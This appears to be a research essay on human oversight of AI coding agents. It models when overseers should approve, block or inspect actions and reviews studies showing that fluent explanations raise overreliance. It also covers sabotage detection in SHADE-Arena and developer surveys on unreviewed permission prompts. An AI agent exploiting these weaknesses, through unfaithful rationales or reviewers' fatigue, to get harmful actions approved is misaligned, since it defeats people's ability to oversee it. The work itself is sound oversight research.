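| | Correct chance that the action is safe | Underreactor's estimate | Underreactor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version, clean | 75% | 62.5% | Approve |
| Detailed version, mildly reassuring | 62.5% | 56.25% | Block |
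| Detailed version, strongly reassuring | 87.5% | 68.75% | Approve |

The underreactor makes no consequential mistakes with the simple version and earns 5.00, but earns only 4.58 with the detailed version because they wrongly block the actions with mildly reassuring explanations. This overseer does better with the simple version even though it is a garbling of the detailed one.

Some rules for updating beliefs distort them systematically, meaning that the person's belief depends only on what the correct belief would be. Whitmeyer proves that Bayes' rule is the only such rule that is strictly Blackwell monotone, which means that a more informative signal never leads to worse results in any decision, and a strictly more informative one leads to better results in at least one.

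Readers who correctly stay at the prior when they learn nothing must never overreact, or some information would be worse than none. If they underreact, they must also treat whole ranges of correct beliefs as the same, or they could lose from extra detail as in the example. But a reader who does this can't benefit from some improvements in the signal, so the guarantee fails.

When there are only two states, such as safe and harmful, part of the guarantee still holds for readers who avoid extreme beliefs but are otherwise correct. More information never hurts them, but it may not help. For example, an overseer might never put the chance of harm below 2%, however good the evidence. If approving a harmful action is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one, approval is justified only when the chance of harm is below 1%, so this overseer will block everything even when explanations are fully faithful.

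For readers who don't follow Bayes' rule, the link between garbling and usefulness mostly fails too. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* shows that the garbling comparison matches some ranking of signals by usefulness only under "divisible" updating rules, which amount to Bayes' rule applied to transformed beliefs. A person with such a rule reaches the same final belief whether two pieces of evidence arrive together or one after the other. By Whitmeyer's theorem, even for such people, the ranking has to leave out some ordinary decisions. So proving that new explanations contain everything the old ones did doesn't prove that overseers will decide better with them.

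### People overreact to weak signals

Experiments have generally found that people underreact to information, and von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest this may be because underreaction is safer. But most of those experiments used fairly strong signals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) cites a survey of over 500 comparable experimental treatments, none of which used a signal that pointed to the right state less than 60% of the time.

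Augenblick and colleagues ran an online experiment with 500 people. A computer picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the chance that the deck was green. In the main version, the share of diamonds in one deck equaled the share of spades in the other. For example, if the green deck was 55% diamonds, the purple deck was 45% diamonds, and seeing a diamond should have raised the estimate for green from 50% to 55%.

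People moved too far when the correct answer was below 60% and not far enough when it was above about 67%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at about 64%. If *S* is the strength of a signal, measured as the logarithm of the odds it should produce from an even prior, people on average behaved as though its strength were

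0.88 × *S*^0.76.

According to this formula, people who should say 51% say nearly 52%, and people who should say 90% say about 83%.

Augenblick and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions. The errors also shrank over the twelve rounds. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed similar errors, moving too much when the outcome was far off and news was likely to be weak, and too little near the end.

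Nobody in this experiment read an explanation of an AI's action, so applying the results to overseers is an inference. When the disclosure rate is low, a clean explanation is weak evidence of safety, because harmful actions get one almost as often as safe ones. If the formula carries over, overseers would overestimate disclosure rates below about 45% and underestimate higher ones. Explanations with low disclosure rates would then be the most dangerous, because their true rates are most likely to be below the break-even point and each mistaken decision to trust them does more harm.

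In the risky queue, however, the formula predicts that the overseer would still block. They would read a rate of 30% as about 33%, well below the 56% at which they would start to approve. This kind of overreaction matters only where blocking is narrowly the better default. For example, if 12% of actions are harmful, the break-even rate is 18.5%. An overseer who reads a true rate of 15% as nearly 20% will then approve actions with clean explanations, but lose only about 0.04 per action.

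An overseer would have to make a bigger mistake to lose as much as the face-value reader. The participants knew what was in both decks, but an overseer usually has to guess the disclosure rate, and a convincing explanation could push that guess much too high. The next section covers experiments on people reading AI explanations, which are better evidence of how often that happens.

Augenblick and colleagues also let people pay to see cards. Most bought at least one when the decks were so similar that no card was worth its price. When the decks differed enough that buying three was best, 81% bought fewer. Overseers who behaved the same way would ask for too many weak explanations and too few strong ones.

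### When people don't distinguish misses from false alarms

*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested a decision closer to approving or blocking. In the laboratory experiment, 207 people stood to lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, and could pay $5 for full protection. Buying protection corresponds to blocking, and it saves money on average when the chance of a black ball is above 25%.

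Before deciding, participants got a hint from a randomly picked member of a group of "gremlins". Honest gremlins reported the true color. Others always said "black", which produced false alarms, or always said "white", which produced misses. Participants knew the prior and the makeup of the group, but not which gremlin had given the hint.

A group of honest and always-white gremlins works like the explanations in the running example. A black hint proves that the ball is black, but the ball may still be black after a white hint. After a white hint from such a group, the chance of a black ball averaged 12%. Protection was the best choice in 6% of these cases, but people bought it in 24%. After a black hint, when the ball was certain to be black, they put the chance of that at only about 62% on average.

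People who knew that hints could be wrong therefore trusted them too little, which is the opposite of the mistake made by someone who takes explanations at face value. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, but these participants could see the exact makeup of each group. An overseer who has never seen an error rate has much less reason to doubt a clean explanation.

Some people distrusted hints that had to be true. If a group contained only honest and always-black gremlins, a white hint proved that the ball was white. Yet 28% of people paid for protection, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many participants didn't distinguish misses from false alarms. When asked how they had decided, 70 of 206 people mentioned how many dishonest gremlins there were, or just that there were some. An overseer who has seen many false alarms might also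 start to doubt clean explanations, even if the agent never misses a harmful action.

The same confusion affected how much people would pay for hints. Their offers fell by about the same amount for misses as for false alarms, no matter how likely a black ball was. But misses should matter more when black balls are common, and false alarms when black balls are rare. Ugarov and colleagues found that neither attitudes to risk nor errors in updating beliefs could fully explain this.

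In the risky queue, each extra percentage point of misses raises the loss per action by 0.018, and each extra point of false alarms raises it by 0.008. In the routine queue, the increases are 0.0045 and 0.0095. Of the two methods compared earlier, A had 40% misses and no false alarms, and B had 10% misses and 20% false alarms. An overseer who added up these rates would prefer B in both queues, although A is better in the routine one.

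## What experiments show about people reading AI explanations

People reading an AI's explanation usually have to guess how reliable it is, unlike the participants in the card and gremlin experiments. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them an AI's recommendation with or without an explanation and comparing their decisions.

An explanation can improve discrimination, so that people follow more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones, or it can just raise reliance, so that they follow more of both. In the running example, proposing an action amounts to recommending its approval, and the recommendation is right if the action is safe. Suppose that without explanations, an overseer of the risky queue follows 80% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones.

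| | Right ones followed | Wrong ones followed | Share approved | Correct decisions | Payoff per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 76% | 72% | −0.44 |
| Explanation that only raises reliance | 90% | 70% | 86% | 78% | −0.54 |
| Explanation that improves discrimination | 85% | 40% | 76% | 80% | −0.04 |

Raising reliance makes the overseer correct more often, because most of the recommendations are right. It still lowers the payoff, because a wrong approval costs nine times what a right one earns. Better discrimination is worth 0.40 per action even though the overseer approves exactly as many actions as before. (All three overseers would do better to block everything.)

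More generally, suppose an explanation adds *R* to the share of right recommendations that people follow and *W* to the share of wrong ones. With *p* for the prior and *L* for the loss, the payoff per action changes by

(1 − *p*)*R* − *pLW*.

If *W* is positive, the explanation helps only when *R* is more than *pL*/(1 − *p*) times *W*. That threshold is 2.25 in the risky queue and about 0.47 in the routine one, so an even rise in reliance (*R* = *W*) hurts in the risky queue and helps in the routine one.

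### Explained advice for medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a large Chinese teaching hospital. Each student chose among five drugs in each of 15 cases, making 3,855 decisions in total. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and was right 73.4% of the time. The students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions beforehand.

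The experiment had a 2 by 2 design. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw two drugs with probabilities. Within each format, a random half also saw an explanation. One case described a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a probability of 70% and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation covered the laboratory values and included the argument that statins such as atorvastatin should come first for very high-risk patients.

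Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Their pay depended on both answers, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities. Accuracy here means the probability a student gave the right drug.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 (4.9 to 7.7) |
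| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 (−8.0 to −1.8) |

The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the net effect was a gain of 3.3 percentage points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9).

Most of the gain came from students whose first choice had been wrong. When the AI was right, explanations raised their accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. Students whose first choice had been right gained almost nothing from explanations when the AI was right, since they were already at 96%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%.

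To measure trust, Khanna and colleagues asked what accuracy a student must have had in mind to change their answer as much as they did. If a student starts with probability *q* on the drug that the AI then recommends, and believes the AI is right with probability *m*, Bayes' rule puts their new probability at

*qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)/4).

The formula includes a 4 because a wrong AI could have picked any of the four incorrect drugs. The AI is actually right 73% of the time, so a student who starts out 30% confident in its answer should end up 82% confident. A student who ends up 90% confident is treating the AI as if it were right 84% of the time.

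| Accuracy that students' changes implied | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students who saw explanations trusted the AI's advice more than its record justified, even when the advice was wrong. Students who saw no explanations also trusted it too much. When the AI was right, explanations accounted for only 4.3 of the 15.2 points of excess trust. The excess itself is uncertain because it is measured from 73%, while the instructions said only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so assuming 80% was consistent with them. The difference between the two groups is therefore better evidence than how far their trust was from 73%.

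These students were only mildly credulous compared with the reader who takes explanations at face value. They acted as though the AI were somewhat better than it was, and explanations slightly strengthened this tendency.

### How much a wrong answer has to cost

The net gain of 3.3 points counts an error caused by an explanation as exactly as bad as a correct answer is good. Suppose that such an error costs *c* times what an extra correct answer gains. The net effect is then

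0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 × *c* = 4.6 − 1.32*c*,

which turns negative once *c* is above about 3.5. At the running example's ratio of nine to one, it would be equivalent to losing 7.3 points of accuracy. The harm from wrong advice is the less precise of the two estimates. At the ends of its 95% interval, the break-even ratio would be 2.1 or 9.3, so a ratio of nine is close to the edge of what the data allow.

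The share of recommendations that are wrong matters as much as the harm each wrong one does. Suppose explanations raised an overseer's approval rate by 6.3 percentage points for safe actions and 4.9 points for harmful ones. The ratio of *R* to *W* would be about 1.3. That is too low for the risky queue, where showing the explanations would lose 0.038 per action, but more than enough for the routine queue, where it would gain 0.038 per action.

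Applying the students' results to approvals is only an illustration. The students chose among five drugs, and the scoring rule gave them no reason to worry more about following bad advice than about missing good advice. They might have read the explanations more skeptically if a mistaken approval had been nine times as bad as a mistaken rejection. An experiment could test this by paying participants accordingly.

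### Probabilities, confidence and competence

The harm from explanations looked larger when the advice included probabilities. Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to protect students from bad advice by reminding them that the AI was unsure.

| Accuracy | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
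| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities. The 3.1-point drop among students who didn't see them was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a stated probability of 70% leaves room for doubt, which a fluent explanation then removes. Their trust measure fits this account. Without explanations, students who saw probabilities overestimated the AI in 63.5% of decisions with wrong advice, compared with 75.8% for those who didn't. With explanations, the rates were almost the same, at 76.2% and 77.0%.

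Part of the result has a simpler explanation. When the AI's first drug was wrong, the second one on the list could still be right, so students who saw both had more accuracy to lose. Even with an explanation, these students did better on wrong advice than students who saw a single drug with no explanation. The estimates of harm have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the 3.5-point gap between them could easily be chance. The trust figures also call for some caution because they come from a breakdown of 1,156 decisions with wrong advice, while the main results include 1,028.

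Khanna and colleagues also split the students by the accuracy and confidence of their first answers. The last two columns below follow from the two effects and the AI's 73% accuracy.

| First answers | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 | 10.9 |
| Less accurate, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 | 4.3 |
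| More accurate, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 | 2.3 |
| More accurate, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Students who were often wrong but sure of themselves gained the most. Those who were more accurate but less sure lost slightly on average, because they dropped justified doubts after reading explanations of wrong advice. At a cost ratio of nine, only the first group would still benefit. Khanna and colleagues use these differences to argue for showing explanations selectively.

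This analysis was exploratory, and the groups were small. The harm of 3.7 points in the first group has a standard error of 3.6, so that group's break-even ratio could be far from 10.9. In a regression covering all the students, the groups did not differ significantly in how much explanations hurt them when the AI was wrong. The pattern is plausible, but this evidence alone is too weak for a company to use in deciding which reviewers see explanations.

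### Were the wrong explanations equally persuasive?

Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to language models giving equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers take good reasons as a sign of a right answer. Their theory multiplies the weight of the AI's advice by exp(λ*q*), where *q* now stands for how good the explanation seems and λ for how easily the reader is swayed. They assume the average *q* is the same for right and wrong advice.

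That equality is an assumption, and the data can't confirm it directly because nobody in the experiment rated how convincing the explanations were. The trust figures allow a rough check, because in this theory an explanation should multiply a student's odds that the AI is right by the same factor whether the AI is right or wrong. Going by the averages, the factor was about 1.4 when the AI was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether students found the explanations equally convincing in both cases or somewhat more convincing when the AI was right.

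By contrast, on another measure, explanations increased students' movement in response to the AI's advice by 2.3 percentage points when it was right and 7.7 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues interpret this as students becoming worse at telling right advice from wrong. But when the AI was right, students had more often chosen its drug already, so they had less room to move. The experiment clearly shows that explanations didn't protect students from wrong advice, but it is much weaker evidence that they made students worse at recognizing it.

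Equal persuasiveness would mean that an overseer could learn nothing from how convincing an explanation sounds, and that the harm comes from readers who treat it as evidence.

### More persuasive wording

If fluent reasons sway people whether or not the reasons are right, more persuasive reasons should increase reliance and lower accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, predicted this before running an experiment with 320 online participants. Each participant made 20 predictions about real people from public datasets, either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a school student passed a class. They saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

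One group saw the prediction alone. The others also saw an explanation, which GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, but reliance did. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The increase was smaller for the persuasive style and seemed to taper off for the extreme one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

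In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at the AI's right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and in some groups more. That may be why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy. On a task with two answers and an AI that is right 70% of the time, following an extra 10% of its predictions, right and wrong alike, should raise accuracy by four percentage points. If reliance rises more for wrong predictions than for right ones, much of that gain disappears.

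About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and about 31% were when they also saw a neutral explanation. With the two persuasive styles, the shares were 22.5% and 23.8%, though these differences were not statistically significant. People also took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations had no clear benefit even though participants, unlike many overseers, got feedback on every answer, which should have helped them learn when to distrust the AI.

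### Reviewers who stop overriding

Researchers knew the right answers in both of these experiments, but screening proposals for new ventures is more like ordinary professional judgment. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 innovations. The innovations had been entered in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a program that supports social ventures. Evaluators worked alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

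Lane and colleagues' results changed between versions of their paper. In 2025, they reported that evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than those working alone, and that rationales added no further improvement. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The 2026 version is less favorable to rationales. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions when they came without a rationale but not when they came with one. An abstract for a November 2026 talk in the academic seminar series TECHNIS describes the standard of comparison as an independent expert benchmark.

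According to Wright, the newer version attributes the difference to productive overrides, where a person recognizes that a recommendation is wrong and goes against it. Evaluators who were given rationales made fewer of these overrides. They were especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% when they hadn't seen its recommendation. If these figures are right, rationales barely changed how often people followed the AI overall, so the drop in productive overrides must reflect a change in which recommendations they followed. People given rationales were then worse at telling good recommendations from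 bad ones.

In the running example, rationales that made an overseer reject too many actions would do fairly little harm. But at an approval prompt, a coding agent explains why its own action should go ahead, so its rationale pushes the overseer towards the more harmful mistake of approving a bad action. This effect may be weaker than the effect on rejections, because evaluators were easier to push towards rejection, which preserves the status quo. The experts' judgments are also only a benchmark, since nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

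### Help on questions the AI finds hard

Human oversight is most useful when the person can catch the AI's mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and an AI could do better together than either could alone. They assembled 1,886 questions on knowledge, facts, long documents and deception, and collected answers from more than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

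On the main test set, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority vote of several people scored 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored about 78%. The best practical method, which used the AI's and the people's confidence to choose between their answers, scored 69.3%. The AI's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly, and on the deception questions it did not predict them at all.

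Xu and colleagues then tried helping people on questions where the AI was least confident. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions, this help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI answered correctly and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

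Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance, and their qualitative analysis gives some support. Participants often anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. But overreliance should make people worse on questions the AI gets wrong, and on average they showed no sign of that. The AI got about 76 of the 122 questions wrong, so the 5.3-point gain on those questions, if real, would account for a third of the overall gain. The help clearly worked where the AI was right, but the study was too small to tell whether it worked elsewhere.

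The control group saw no AI output, so the comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from seeing two answers and how much from seeing reasons for them. Participants could find that the second answer was the right one, as Khanna's students did with their two drugs.

In another form of help, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not raise it on any of the three deception datasets. The AI had split the conversations up by topic, for instance into pieces of gardening advice, and none of its smaller questions were about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. An explanation of an agent's action could fail in the same way if it covered every detail of the command but not whether anyone wanted it run.

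One of those datasets, SHADE-Arena, closely resembles the overseer's task, since it concerns AI agents that may be sabotaging their work. Without help, people scored 42.2% and the AI 57.8%. People tended to notice warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI tended to catch sabotage hidden in routine operations.

### Where explanations have helped

These results are not unusual. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as showing that explanations based on rules or input features often don't improve people's decisions more than the prediction alone does. They also cite an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues, at a public art festival, in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. Marusich and colleagues take these mixed findings as a sign that the effect depends on the task.

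Researchers don't always agree on whether an experiment was a success. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites the sentiment experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations make people trust the AI too much and harm the team's performance. Xu and colleagues cite it among studies in which people and AI together outperformed either alone when the interaction was well designed. Both descriptions have some basis. The teams did well when people could see the AI's confidence, and adding explanations made people follow wrong recommendations more often.

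Showing people only an AI's confidence in its answer may help them catch more errors than showing them an explanation. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave its estimated probability of being right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The first version of their paper called this a "persuasion paradox". In an August 2026 revision, Cohen and colleagues dropped that term, reported that the differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), and concluded that no single kind worked best everywhere. The gap is large enough to be worth testing again with more people.

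An explanation might also help by exposing a flaw in the advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people made fairer parole decisions when they saw explanations about fairness. The study measured fairness, not whether people could tell right advice from wrong, but the explanations served a purpose similar to that of a flag warning about flawed advice. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations to control how biased the advice was, and they acknowledge that this limits what the results imply for real systems.

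### Changing how faithful the explanation is

None of the main experiments above varied faithfulness. Khanna and colleagues varied whether students saw an explanation, and Marusich and colleagues varied its style. Neither group established whether GPT-4o's text reflected the reasons for its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as separate qualities that need separate tests, and these experiments measure usefulness.

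The experiment with random heatmaps on hotel reviews comes closer to testing faithfulness, because words picked at random can't reflect what the classifier used. The random heatmaps produced most of the gain that the real ones did. But the participants were reading short reviews, not an agent's reasoning.

In a 2025 experiment on misinformation by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. That is worse than the equal persuasiveness that Khanna and colleagues assume, because a reader who took persuasiveness as a sign of truth would tend to favor the deceptive explanations. But the model was told to argue for a false conclusion, whereas an unfaithful explanation can accompany a correct one.

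A direct test would fix the disclosure rate. Researchers could write explanations for a set of safe and harmful actions so that they flag half or four-fifths of the harmful actions, and tell only some participants the rate. The parole study used simulated explanations, which shows that researchers can control them this way. Comparing the groups would show how closely people's decisions follow the true rate, and whether they decide more like the face-value reader or like the wary participants who knew how many gremlins were dishonest.

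### Students, crowds and professional overseers

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, so the results may not carry over to professionals who approve actions as part of their job. Khanna and colleagues argue that practicing doctors would probably be more susceptible than the students in their study because doctors are short of time. That is possible, but doctors also know more and have more often seen confident advice turn out wrong.

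The study's data suggest why knowledge might not be enough to protect professionals from being misled. Suppose a professional always started with the right answer and then reacted to explanations as the students who started with the right answer did. The professional would gain 0.6 points when the AI was right and lose 14.4 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 73% of the time, the net loss would be about 3.5 points, even though the students as a whole gained 3.3. This calculation assumes that experts are as easily swayed as those students, who may have been right partly by luck. Testing that assumption would require an experiment with experts.

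Some evidence comes from professionals, though it concerns AI answers rather than explanations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI, so even experienced people can evidently be misled. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 228 evaluators in the screening experiment were 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community. Separate results for the two groups would be more informative about oversight than the combined figures.

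The experiments also used AIs that were often wrong. The students in Khanna's study saw a wrong recommendation in about one case in four, and Marusich's participants in roughly three out of ten. An overseer of the routine queue would see a harmful action one time in twenty, and could approve dozens of safe actions in a row. People could become more trusting under those conditions than in a 20-question study, but a short experiment with frequent errors can't show how much.

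A professional overseer may know things about the setting that the AI doesn't, an advantage that no participant had. The medical students and the AI worked from the same case description, so a student who disagreed with the AI was usually the less reliable of the two. But a programmer may know that a colleague on leave still needs one of the old branches. These experiments don't show whether a fluent explanation would persuade the programmer not to act on that knowledge.

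## When an explanation replaces checking

A programmer who doesn't know whether a colleague still needs an old branch can look up who last changed it, or ask. The running example has so far left out this kind of checking. Suppose the overseer can now inspect an action before deciding, and that an inspection always reveals whether the action is harmful. The time and effort of each inspection count as a loss of 0.3.

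### What a skipped inspection costs

In the routine queue, 95% of actions are safe. Inspecting every action earns +1 for each safe one and loses 0.3 per inspection, an average of 0.65 per action. Approving everything averages only 0.50, so an overseer without explanations should inspect. In the risky queue, inspecting everything averages 0.50, compared with 0 for blocking everything.

Two thresholds now replace the 10% rule. If *q* is the chance of harm after the overseer has read the explanation, the overseer should inspect when *q* is between about 3.3% and 70%. Inspecting reduces expected value by 0.3. It avoids the expected loss of 9*q* from approving at once, so it is better than approving when *q* is above about 3.3%. It also keeps the expected gain of 1 − *q* that blocking at once would give up, so it is better than blocking when *q* is below 70%.

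A face-value reader trusts every clean explanation, so sees no reason to inspect after receiving one. In the routine queue, this reader still earns 0.50 + 0.45φ, which is less than 0.65 when the disclosure rate φ is below 1/3.

An overseer who knows the disclosure rate keeps inspecting actions with clean explanations up to a slightly higher value of φ. Flagged actions need no inspection because they are always harmful, so this policy earns 0.65 + 0.015φ. Approving actions with clean explanations without inspecting them earns more once φ exceeds 0.15/0.435, or about 0.34.

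| Disclosure rate | Routine queue, rate known | Routine queue, face-value reader | Risky queue, rate known | Risky queue, face-value reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.000 |
| 20% | 0.653 | 0.590 | 0.512 | −0.640 |
| 33.3% | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.520 | −0.400 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.530 | −0.100 |
| 80% | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.548 | 0.440 |
| 100% | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

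When the overseer could only approve or block, an explanation that disclosed nothing did no harm in the routine queue. Now that the overseer can also check, the same explanation leaves an overseer who takes it at face value 0.15 worse off per action. Over-trust can therefore do damage even where approving is the better default, if the explanation replaces a worthwhile check. In the risky queue, explanations now have to disclose 83% of harmful actions before they stop hurting this overseer, up from 56%.

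How much damage an explanation does depends on what the overseer would have done without it. If the overseer would have approved routine actions without looking, there were no checks for the explanation to replace.

### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose how much to check by weighing the effort against the benefits. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or simply accept it, and accepting takes the least effort. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) only if it makes verifying much easier.

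They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, where it saved the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, so an explanation apparently has to save a lot of work to reduce over-reliance.

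People accepted more wrong answers when the path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted, and about as many as when they had no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

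The thresholds in the running example behave the same way. Inspecting is better than approving when *q* exceeds the cost of inspection divided by the loss, so a lower inspection cost or a larger loss makes checking worthwhile at a lower risk. Suppose an explanation discloses no harm but lists who last used each branch, with links to the records, and this cuts the cost of inspection from 0.3 to 0.1. Inspecting everything in the routine queue then earns 0.85. An overseer who never inspects would earn as much only if explanations disclosed 78% of harmful actions.

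These experiments varied how much work it took to check an explanation, but they didn't test partial faithfulness. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the error, a disclosure rate of 100%. A one-line description in a permission prompt is quick to read, but it may reveal nothing about the command. An overseer who treats reading the description like following the path will think they have checked the command when they haven't.

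### What developers say they check

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for individual kinds ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

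Developers who read an agent's code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards can't replace checking commands before approving them.

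Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Because of time, fatigue or the amount of text, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or read only part of it. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

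A flag in an explanation has no effect if the overseer approves the action without reading it. If explanations disclose 80% of harmful actions, but the overseer reads only half the explanations and approves the remaining actions unread, the effective disclosure rate is 40%. In the risky queue, this lowers the average value per action from 0.44, which the overseer would get by reading and following every explanation, to −0.28.

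The cost-benefit account predicts that people check more when more is at stake, and the two surveys give mixed support. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals for six of the seven kinds of action.

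A possible reason is that heavy users hear about more incidents but also face more prompts, so careful review takes them more effort. The adjustment may not have fully captured this. The benefits of checking also differ from those in the maze, where participants earned the bonus for each correct answer. A programmer who approves a bad deletion may not learn of it for weeks, and a colleague may bear the loss. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so neither shows how often people miss a harmful action.

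### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

Anthropic's data come closer to measuring that. The 97% approval rate it reported in August 2026 is weak evidence by itself, since a perfect inspector of the routine queue would approve 95% of actions. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice the unsafe ones.

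The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's response. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

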